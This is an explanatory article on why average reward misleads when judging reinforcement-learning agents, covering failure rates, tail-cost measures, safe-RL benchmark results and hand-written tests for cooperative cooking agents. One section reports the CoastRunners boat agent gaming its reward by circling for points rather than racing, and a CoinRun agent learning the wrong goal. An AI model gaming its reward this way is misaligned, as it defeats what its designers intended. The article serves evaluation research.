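# Why Total Reward Is Not Enough to Evaluate Reinforcement-Learning Agents, and How Edge-Case Audits Are Run Before Deployment

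## What total reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of decisions. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, observes what happens, receives a number that scores its latest step, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its later scores. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. People usually judge whether an agent is ready for release by its total reward, which is the sum of its scores in a test run, averaged over many runs. This average can be excellent even if the agent crashes once in every hundred runs. An edge-case audit is an organised search for such runs before release.

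### From a single step to a headline score

An agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the policy picks again. A reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ assigns a number to taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. An episode is one full run from a starting situation to an end, such as one drive or one game.

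Most training and much testing happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, because simulated episodes take few resources to run and a simulated crash hurts nobody. Each test episode has a configuration, the settings that define it. For a driving agent, these are settings such as the shape of the road, the starting position, and how the other drivers behave. The operating distribution is how often each configuration would occur when the agent is in actual use.

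The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\tau$ stands for everything that happened in the episode. The total reward of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return, which testers estimate by averaging over $n$ test episodes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(\tau_i).$$

Agents are also trained to maximize total reward. Jonnalagadda and Namboori (2026) write in *Beyond Expectation* that this is still the convention and that it leaves policies exposed to rare, catastrophic events. They instead train on an exponential function of the return, with a single parameter that sets how heavily bad outcomes weigh.

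An imaginary driving agent, A, earns a return of 100 in every episode. A second agent, B, drives faster and earns 112 in 99 percent of episodes, but in the other 1 percent it crashes and earns minus 1,000. Averaged over episodes, B's total reward is $0.99 \times 112 - 0.01 \times 1000 = 100.88$, which is higher than A's.

### Failure rate, constraint cost and the worst tenth

The simplest supplement is a count. A tester names an unacceptable event in advance, such as a collision or a fall, and calls any episode that contains it a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, define the failure rate as

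$$p = \mathbb{E}[F(X, Z)],$$

where $X$ is a configuration from the operating distribution, $Z$ covers all the remaining chance in the agent and its surroundings, and $F$ equals 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. For A, $p$ is 0. For B it is 0.01, and no amount of fast driving in the other 99 percent of episodes can offset it.

Some bad behaviour comes in degrees, such as the seconds a car spends above a speed limit or the number of obstacles a robot brushes against. Researchers measure it with a constraint cost, a running total kept separate from the reward and compared with a budget $d$. If $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost of one step, the episode's cost is $C(\tau) = \sum_t c(s_t, a_t)$, and the usual requirement is that its average stay within budget, $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the separation with the example of a car that earns money per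 trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

A budget on the average cost brings the averaging back in, though. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, take a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, comfortably inside a budget of 25, while one episode in ten runs to four times the budget. They therefore report conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average outcome over a stated worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For costs, where high is bad,

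$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(u)\,du,$$

where $Q_C(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is the mean of the ten most costly episodes, which here is 100. For returns, where low is bad, the integral runs over the bottom of the distribution, from 0 to $\alpha$. B's worst tenth consists of the 1 percent of episodes with a crash and another 9 percent at 112, so its CVaR is $(0.01 \times (-1000) + 0.09 \times 112)/0.1 = 0.8$.

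| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward (mean return) | 100 | 100.88 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 1 percent |
| Mean constraint cost, at 1 per crash | 0 | 0.01 |
| CVaR of return, worst 10 percent | 100 | 0.8 |

CVaR depends a good deal on the choice of the share $\alpha$, so a figure reported without it is close to meaningless. B averages minus 1,000 over the worst 1 percent of episodes, but over the worst half it averages 89.76, which looks almost acceptable.

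*BCPPO* (2026), a paper on training that accounts for tail costs, examined 175 trained policies and found 18, about one in ten, that kept their mean cost within budget while their CVaR exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task had no such policies, so a good mean cost is some evidence of a tolerable tail. Tetteh and Fleming measured far wider gaps between the mean and the tail on harder navigation tasks.

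### Three ways a bad episode drops out of the score

The reward function penalises Agent B's crash, but averaging dilutes the penalty. The minus 1,000 is still visible among the individual returns in the test logs. Publishing the failure count or the CVaR beside the mean is enough to reveal the crash and requires no further testing.

Sometimes the reward does not record an unwanted event at all. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used that score as the reward, assuming it would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly,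 rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this result to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make learning easier, because the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

No statistic of the return would have revealed the boat's failure. Its mean return was high, and because the reward included no bonus for finishing and no penalty for fires, a low return would not have identified the episodes in which it failed to finish or caught fire. Knox, Allievi and colleagues explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that a reward function does not measure outcomes it omits, so a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may learn to accelerate and brake hard. To find such a fault, somebody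 has to define the missing event and count it, or watch the agent. Nkhumise (2026), in *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, treats watching as indispensable because cumulative reward does not always represent the behaviour its designers wanted.

Even when the reward function is correct, total reward can also miss a fault if the situation that would expose it never comes up. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach and collect it. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand wall had earned the same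 return in every training episode, so no test on those levels could have shown which one the agent had learned.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result, and found that surprisingly little variety in training fixed the problem. An agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The lesson for evaluators is to vary the test set as well, because running ten thousand more episodes with the coin at the wall would only have estimated a misleading number more precisely.

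### How little a clean test proves

Ordinary testing can reveal Agent B's fault but often will not. The chance that 100 episodes contain no crash is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. In that case the measured mean is 112, twelve points above A, and the measured CVaR is also 112 because there is no crash in the tail. There is another 37 percent chance of exactly one crash, which gives the true mean of 100.88, about level with A. In the remaining 26 percent of tests, B crashes at least twice and scores below 90, clearly worse than A. Distinguishing B's true lead of 0.88 from zero at two standard errors would take more than 60,000 episodes.

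What may a tester conclude after $n$ episodes without a failure? If the true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact expression for medical trials, where the same problem arises with side effects that no patient has yet shown:

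$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to minus 3. If an agent completes 100 test episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, three times B's. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 episodes without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

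Drug-safety specialists use the same rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating $3/n$ as the frequency of an event can make some events that trials never observed seem more common than they are. Because $3/n$ is only an upper bound, an agent with 100 clean episodes may well be perfectly safe, even though the test has not shown that it is.

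Uesato and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to an agent's failure rate per episode, $p$. When $p$ is small, a test of $k/p$ episodes misses every failure with probability close to $e^{-k}$, which is 37 percent for $1/p$ episodes and 5 percent for $3/p$. (They state that a test of $2/p$ episodes will find no failures more than half the time, but their formula gives 14 percent.) In their experiments, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of ordinary size would almost certainly find no falls.

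The $3/n$ bound also applies only to the distribution the test episodes came from. Ten thousand runs without a failure on dry roads bound the failure rate there at 0.03 percent, but not the failure rate in snow. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place and still failed when the coin was moved.

Training adds another source of chance. Reinforcement learning starts from random numbers and explores at random, so two training runs with the same code produce different policies. Each run has a seed, the number that starts its random generator, and a published score is often an average over a handful of seeds. Agarwal (2021), in *RLiable*, warned that such averages are unstable enough to produce spurious claims of progress. More recent work still finds this problem. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3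 seeds with results from 20. Three seeds did not settle the ranking of the methods. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for computer security, found that 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple runs or variance. It recommends at least five runs.

An audit before release usually covers one finished policy, but variation between training runs matters when the developer retrains, because the old failure count does not carry over to the new policy. To compare algorithms more steadily, Agarwal recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. That suits research, but an evaluator looking for disasters needs the lowest quarter. Agarwal also recommends plotting the whole distribution of scores, which is useful for both research and audits.

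### If the price of a crash were right

A defender of total reward has a good answer to most of this. Agent B has the higher mean reward because each crash subtracts 1,000. If a crash really is only that bad, B is the better agent, and discomfort about its worst episodes is no argument against it. If a crash is worse than that, the penalty is too small. With any penalty above 1,088, A has the higher mean, and at 10,000 B's mean falls to 10.88. On this view, a separate failure count only compensates for a badly written reward, and it would be better to correct the reward itself.

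Reinforcement learning has long worked with the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues proved exactly when it holds. The evaluator must be able to compare any two prospects, and their preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. If a prospect ranks between a good one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad must be equally attractive. The last condition governs how preferences between two futures carry over when the same step precedes both. If an evaluator's preferences meet all these conditions, there is a reward function whose expected sum ranks every policy according to those preferences.

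Some reasonable-looking safety goals fail these conditions. One is a limit on average cost, under which a policy that exceeds the limit ranks below one that stays within it. If each policy is mixed half and half with a very cautious one, both mixtures may fall within the limit, and the riskier mixture then ranks higher because it earns more reward. Bowling and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that constraints can violate the mixing condition. Risk aversion is also a problem. For example, someone may prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot, in general, reproduce such preferences across all policies.

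These results weaken the case for total reward less than they may seem to. Bowling and colleagues note that their own example of a risk-averse goal becomes expressible once the state includes a record of what the agent has already earned. A crash is also a discrete event that a simulator can detect, so a fixed penalty can express how bad it is without any special attitude to risk. For catastrophes of that kind, the defender's objection holds in principle, but it is hard to apply because someone has to measure the mean and set the penalty.

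In Uesato and colleagues' example of the measurement problem, a car company decides that one crash for which its car is to blame outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each clean mile counts as 1 and each such crash as minus 100 million, the expected return per mile is roughly $1 - 10^8 p$, where $p$ is the crash rate per mile. This is negative when $p$ exceeds one in 100 million. If the company tests the car for a million miles without a crash, the measured return is 1 per mile, the best possible. But by the rule of three, the crash rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which would make the true expected return minus 299 per mile. The test is therefore too short to distinguish an excellent car from a ruinous one, even though the reward function is right and the average is calculated correctly.

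Raising the penalty for a crash also makes the average return harder to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee for averages, requires at least $a^2 \ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the true mean with confidence $1-\delta$, where $a$ is the range of possible outcomes. Increasing that range by a factor of $10^8$ multiplies the requirement by $10^{16}$. This guarantee is pessimistic because it ignores how rare crashes are, and a calculation from the variance brings the figure back to about 100 million miles. But with such a large penalty, estimating the return is essentially estimating the failure rate and multiplying it by a large number. The company may as well report the failure rate and focus on methods that find rare failures faster than random driving does, such as importance sampling.

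The size of the crash penalty is the other difficulty. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and were able to calculate returns for nine of them. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how often a car would have to crash before staying parked became the better option under each reward. Even under the strictest, driving was still better for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards. Agent B's reward can be checked the same way. Even with a penalty of 1,000 against a gain of 112, driving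 earns more on average than staying parked, which returns zero, for any agent that crashes in fewer than about 10 percent of episodes.

Mild penalties have a practical use early in training. If the penalty for crashing is too large, a clumsy agent may correctly learn that it should not move, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its full size as the agent gets better. It is still unclear who should decide the full size. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road all have a stake in it, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward conforms to such interests. Some of those people may object to using a single reward at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a single reward cannot represent goods that a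 person considers incomparable, or for which no common unit exists. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had set their rewards without deliberating over these interests, adjusting them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive to the team's satisfaction.

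## Safety-Gymnasium robots and the cost of their worst episodes

A designer can set a limit on constraint cost instead of deciding in advance how large a penalty a crash should carry. Researchers call this constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning, and they mostly test it on simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks, that extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and kinds of hazard. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming used it to measure how much cost robots accumulate in their worst episodes. On tasks where the robot must steer around hazards, none of the standard training methods they tested kept that cost within the limit.

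### Hazards, speed limits and a budget of 25

In the navigation tasks, a robot moves around a flat arena. The name PointGoal1 stands for the robot (Point, a very simple one), the task (reach a goal) and the difficulty level. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The robot also earns a bonus for reaching the goal, which then jumps to a new random place. Eight hazards lie on the floor at level 1, and the robot pays a cost whenever it is inside one. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten fragile vases. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts from a new random layout. PointButton1 is busier. There the robot must press the correct one of four buttons, and Safety-Gymnasium charges it for pressing a wrong one, entering a hazard or touching one of four moving obstacles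 called gremlins.

In the locomotion tasks, a legged robot earns reward by running and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the developers trained each robot without a limit for a million steps and set the limit at half its top speed. A robot trained only for reward therefore exceeds the limit almost constantly. In Ji and colleagues' results, a four-legged "ant" trained this way had a mean cost of about 958 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

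The usual budget is 25 per episode. In a task with one kind of violation, this lets the robot spend 2.5 percent of a full episode speeding or inside a hazard. Twenty-five separate one-step visits to a hazard count the same against the budget as one stay of 25 steps.

### How a multiplier enforces the budget

If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected episode cost and $d$ the budget, the standard problem is

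$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Most methods turn this into a single score with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as the price of cost in units of return:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

The policy is adjusted to raise this score. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, it pays to give up one unit of return whenever that saves more than two units of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm also updates the price,

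$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

This update tends to overshoot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, note that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it lags behind the policy. It keeps rising until the cost is back under budget, and by then it may be too high, so the robot alternates between unsafe and overly cautious behavior. They start with a looser budget and tighten it gradually, and they estimate the disturbances that affect the cost so that the multiplier can respond earlier.

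Even a perfectly steady multiplier depends only on the mean cost, so it applies the same penalty to two robots with equal mean costs, no matter how bad one robot's worst episodes are.

### The worst ten episodes in a hundred

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian each add a multiplier to a general-purpose training algorithm, while CPO and FOCOPS handle the constraint within each policy update. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes with its exploratory randomness switched off. The table's tail cost is the CVaR, here the mean cost of the ten worst episodes. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five methods.

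| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
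| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of high-cost episodes that the mean doesn't show. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its ten worst episodes average 139 and account for roughly 73 percent of all the cost. The other 90 episodes average under 6.

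The other eight rows have mean costs two to three and a half times the budget, so a tester who looked only at the mean would have rejected them too. CPO would also have raised suspicion, since its return is 2.9 on a task where three other methods earn about 25. Tetteh and Fleming found other hidden tails on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. Two methods had mean costs of 8 and 20 there, with tail costs of 76 and 204, but their returns of about zero would have raised suspicion as well. These results show that a mean within budget can hide a bad tail, but the clear examples are robots that had barely learned the task.

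### Stricter constraints and the collapse of return

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods for constraining the robot more tightly or directly limiting the cost of its worst episodes.

Feasibility gating trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues return where the network predicts no violation, and elsewhere it only tries to avoid one. Another family shows the robot what fraction of its cost budget is left. This fraction starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/d$ at each step, and once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. A tail-driven multiplier keeps the Lagrangian method but updates the multiplier from the worst tenth of the ten latest training episodes, which is a noisy signal because it comes from a single episode. The most elaborate family trains a network to predict a whole distribution of future costs for each action in each state,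 and penalises the policy for the upper end of that distribution. In principle, this should penalise only the risky actions.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated 17 policies on PointGoal1, including an unconstrained reference, and none had a tail cost within budget. They repeated the test on PointButton1 with the last two families and got returns near zero with tail costs of 200 to 420.

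A robot can achieve nothing and still run up a large cost, because cost accrues at every step it spends inside a hazard. If it stops or moves slowly there, it can exceed its budget many times over. Tetteh and Fleming's plots show cost building up over long stretches of the worst navigation episodes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy the places the robot has to pass through to do its task, in which case even a well-aimed penalty would do little to reduce the cost. Their experiments do not isolate the cause.

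### Why the running robots could be made safe

The results on locomotion were much better. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted upper tail of cost and, during training, explores actions that look promising on optimistic estimates. They counted a method as safe on a task only if its tail cost was at most 25 for every training seed. OQ-SAC passed on the half-cheetah, the ant and the one-legged hopper. On the two-legged walker, four of the five seeds passed and the other was just over the limit, with a tail cost of 28.3. On the half-cheetah, OQ-SAC had a mean return of 2,868 and a tail cost of zero, whereas SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a tail cost of 597.

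The elaborate method was not essential. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost instead of the tail was also safe on every seed for the half-cheetah and the hopper. In a single-seed comparison, SAC-Lagrangian became safe on both robots once Tetteh and Fleming lowered the cost budget used in training to 10 or 5, though its return on the half-cheetah was then 1,693. Training to a stricter budget than the one used for testing is an easy first step for a developer to try.

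The important factor seems to be whether the robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC did so in all of its half-cheetah episodes and 99.5 percent of its walker episodes. On PointButton1, some of its safe episodes had a high return, but only 7 percent of its episodes were safe. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no reward. A plausible reason for the difference is that a running robot can hold its speed just below the limit at every step and still earn reward for moving forward, whereas a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards in each episode.

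To test the effect of hazards within a single task, Tetteh and Fleming varied their number on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90 percent | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94 percent | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62 percent | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34 percent | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63 percent | 397.2 |

The tail mostly grows with the number of hazards, and it was over budget even with one. But each row comes from a single training run, and the agent trained with two hazards evidently failed to learn the task.

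### How far the navigation result reaches

Each tail estimate is an average of ten episodes. If one of them had a cost of 1,000 instead of 100, the estimate would rise by 90, more than three times the budget. Most results are averaged over three training seeds, but the highest ratio in the first table comes from one run, and the study of stricter constraints used one seed per configuration. The tail costs in navigation are so far over budget that noise is unlikely to explain them all, but the ranking of the methods is much less certain.

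The explanation is also less certain than the measurements. In each locomotion task, at least one method controlled the tail, but no method did in any navigation task. The two groups differ in their robots, rewards and sensors as well as in how cost arises, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this and present the frequency of safe, productive episodes as an association.

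Training length may matter even more. Nearly all of their policies trained for a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of its two methods met the mean-cost budget on PointGoal after a million steps. After three million, one did, with a return of 18.1 and a mean cost of 23.3.

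Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, trained for ten million steps and got better results. Their method compares the robot's recent episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, and calculates an upper bound on risk from the difference. If the bound is low enough, the next update is designed to increase reward. Otherwise, it is designed only to reduce cost. A multiplier, by contrast, combines both aims in one update. On PointGoal1, 98.7 percent of episodes in the last fifth of training were within budget, and those episodes had an average return of 9.77.

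That is strong evidence that Tetteh and Fleming's result is not a fixed property of the task. It does not show whether the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was within budget, because Chemingui and colleagues do not report that average for these runs. The worst tenth would consist of the 1.3 percent of episodes that exceeded the budget and another 8.7 percent that did not. With a maximum cost of 1,000 per episode, its average could be anything from about 3 to about 150.

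The results for CPO also vary widely between papers. In Tetteh and Fleming's test on PointGoal1, it had a low mean cost and almost no return. Chemingui and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Only 26 percent of episodes stayed within budget, but the average return in those episodes was 19.21. Ji and colleagues reported that CPO earned 78 percent of an unconstrained robot's return, at a mean cost 10 percent over budget. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a method's published safety record and has to test the policy that will be released.

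### What the other measures reveal

Recent papers use several other measures of safety. The violation rate is the share of episodes that exceed the budget, and the share within budget is the remainder. Violation magnitude is the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget, calculated here over all episodes, with those within budget counted as zero. These measures can rank robots differently, as three imaginary robots show. Over 100 episodes, robot C has a cost of 26 in each of 40 episodes and 5 in each of the rest. Robot D has a cost of 300 in each of two episodes and 2 in each of the rest. Robot E stays parked in a safe spot.

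| Measure | Robot C | Robot D | Robot E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Mean cost | 13.4 | 7.96 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 40 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| Violation magnitude | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Tail cost, worst 10 percent | 26 | 61.6 | 0 |

D does better than C on mean cost and violation rate, but worse on magnitude and tail cost. The better choice between them depends on whether harm grows with cost. If something breaks once the budget is exceeded, C is much worse, because it exceeds the budget in 40 of 100 episodes. D's two long stays in hazards are the greater worry if every step there does a little more damage. E has perfect scores on every safety measure but is not a useful robot.

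The violation rate can reveal frequent violations that the mean cost hides. On Swimmer, a locomotion task, two of Zhang and colleagues' trained policies had mean costs of 22.44 and 21.34, inside the usual budget of 25, yet they violated the constraint 28 and 38 percent of the time. But the rate can also overstate a method's improvement, because it doesn't measure the size of the violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a car to push a box, the violation rate during training fell from 62 percent with an earlier improved multiplier to 42 percent with their new one, while the magnitude of the violations fell only from 12.40 to 11.68.

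Chemingui and colleagues report the share of episodes within budget alongside the average return in those episodes, which would immediately expose robot E. Their method deliberately clips each episode's cost at the budget, so robot D's cost of 300 counts the same as robot C's 26. Milosevic and colleagues' method can also miss large costs. They treat each violation as a chance that the episode ends, and score a policy by its probability of surviving to a random time. They prove that this probability can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without bound. Their method suits limits that should hold at every step, such as the load on a joint, better than a budget that the robot may use up.

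*CRAX* calls a policy safe if its mean cost over 128 episodes is below 25, and reports how often each method was safe across 24 combinations of task and difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96 percent of them, but that figure doesn't measure how many individual episodes stayed below the limit. Among the safe methods, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return in only 2 combinations, while P3O, a less cautious method that was safe in 71 percent, had the highest return in 8.

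*CRAX* also adds up how far a method's mean cost exceeds the budget throughout training. On the speed-limited humanoid running task, three of the four methods it compared this way exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it at the end. Those violations matter a great deal if the robot learns on real hardware, where they would cause real damage. For a policy trained in a simulator, the episodes it runs after training matter more. If the tester records the return and cost of each of these episodes, they can calculate every measure in the table above from the same runs.

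## Overcooked kitchen partners and hand-written tests

A tester can find a Safety-Gymnasium robot's bad episodes by sorting the logs by cost, but an agent that works alongside a person can fail in ways that no cost counter records. It may wait forever for a partner who has walked away, or stand in a gap that the partner needs to get through. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted the unit test from software engineering, which runs a piece of code on one specific input and compares the output with a known right answer. They wrote tests of this kind for agents that play a cooking game and found that the scores were often inconsistent with average reward.

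### The partner as part of the environment

Overcooked-AI is a research version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen, and each can carry one object at a time. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving point. Both chefs receive 20 points for each soup served and nothing for anything else.

To the agent, the partner is part of the environment, like the pots and counters, but much less predictable. If the partner is about to fetch an onion, the agent should get a dish, and if the partner has stopped playing, the agent should fetch both. People also change how they play once they are used to an agent, so its developers cannot know the operating distribution in advance. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by pairing agents with real people, but the players differed so much that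 a clear answer would have taken a huge sample.

They trained their agents with two kinds of simulated partner instead. A cloned partner is a neural network trained on recordings of human games to predict a player's next move. A planning partner follows hand-written logic to list the jobs that need doing, pick one and plan a route. It also has adjustable settings for traits such as how often it pauses.

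### From an imagined situation to a test

Knott and colleagues started their tests by imagining different kinds of situations, such as counters littered with objects, a partner who is new to the game, or a partner who has temporarily stopped playing. They turned each situation into one or two exact starting positions in which the right action would be obvious to a person with enough time to think, and they set a time limit for the agent to take that action. Testers call the pass-or-fail rule for an episode a test oracle.

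Each starting position also had several variants, with the chefs and objects in slightly different places. Tests of ordinary code rarely need such variants, but a trained network may pick up an onion from one counter and ignore it on the next. Finally, the researchers watched trained agents play, joined in and behaved in ways that few people would, and wrote more tests based on what they saw.

| Category | Situation | What the agent must do |
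|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| Partner | The partner is blocking the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| Partner | The agent is in the way of a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Move aside |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
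| Partner, with memory | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

The right answer in a kitchen test is the same whoever the partner is. In the memory tests, the agent has to watch its partner for a while to identify it, since a chef who is standing still may be about to move.

A badly designed test would fail good agents too. To check for this, Knott and colleagues ran the tests on a planning agent set to maximum skill, which they expected to behave sensibly in almost any position. It passed 86 percent of the kitchen tests, 95 percent of the partner tests and 75 percent of the memory tests. The last figure is surprising because the planner remembers only whether it is stuck, in which case it makes random moves. An agent can evidently pass most of the memory tests by doing whichever job is most urgent, so a high score on them does not prove that it has learned anything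 about its partner.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test of memory in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their agent decides which job its partner does. Halfway through an episode, they replace a partner who is faster at preparing ingredients with one who is faster at serving, or the reverse, and the agent can detect the change only from how the new partner works. When tested with unfamiliar partners, agents that had a memory and trained with partners of varied speeds earned more reward than agents without a memory and agents that trained with a single partner.

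### Where test scores and average reward disagreed

Knott and colleagues designed four new layouts to avoid judging the method on the kitchens where they had developed it. They ran 50 episodes per test and scored each agent by the share of episodes it passed. To measure average reward, they paired each agent with 20 held-out partners, ten cloned and ten planning. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on the tests.

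Reward and test results differed most when comparing the simulated humans. A planning agent fitted to human play had an average reward of 77.7, close to the 71.8 of the best cloned players, but it passed 81 percent of the kitchen tests while the clones passed only 21 percent. The gap was smaller on the partner tests (74 against 45 percent) and the memory tests (53 against 29 percent). A clone has learned only what people do in ordinary positions, so it has little basis for choosing an action in an unusual one.

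Starting each training episode from a moment in a recorded human game, instead of always from the usual position, raised test scores in nearly every category. But average reward stayed level for agents trained with cloned partners and fell for those trained with planning partners, so a developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to adopt the change.

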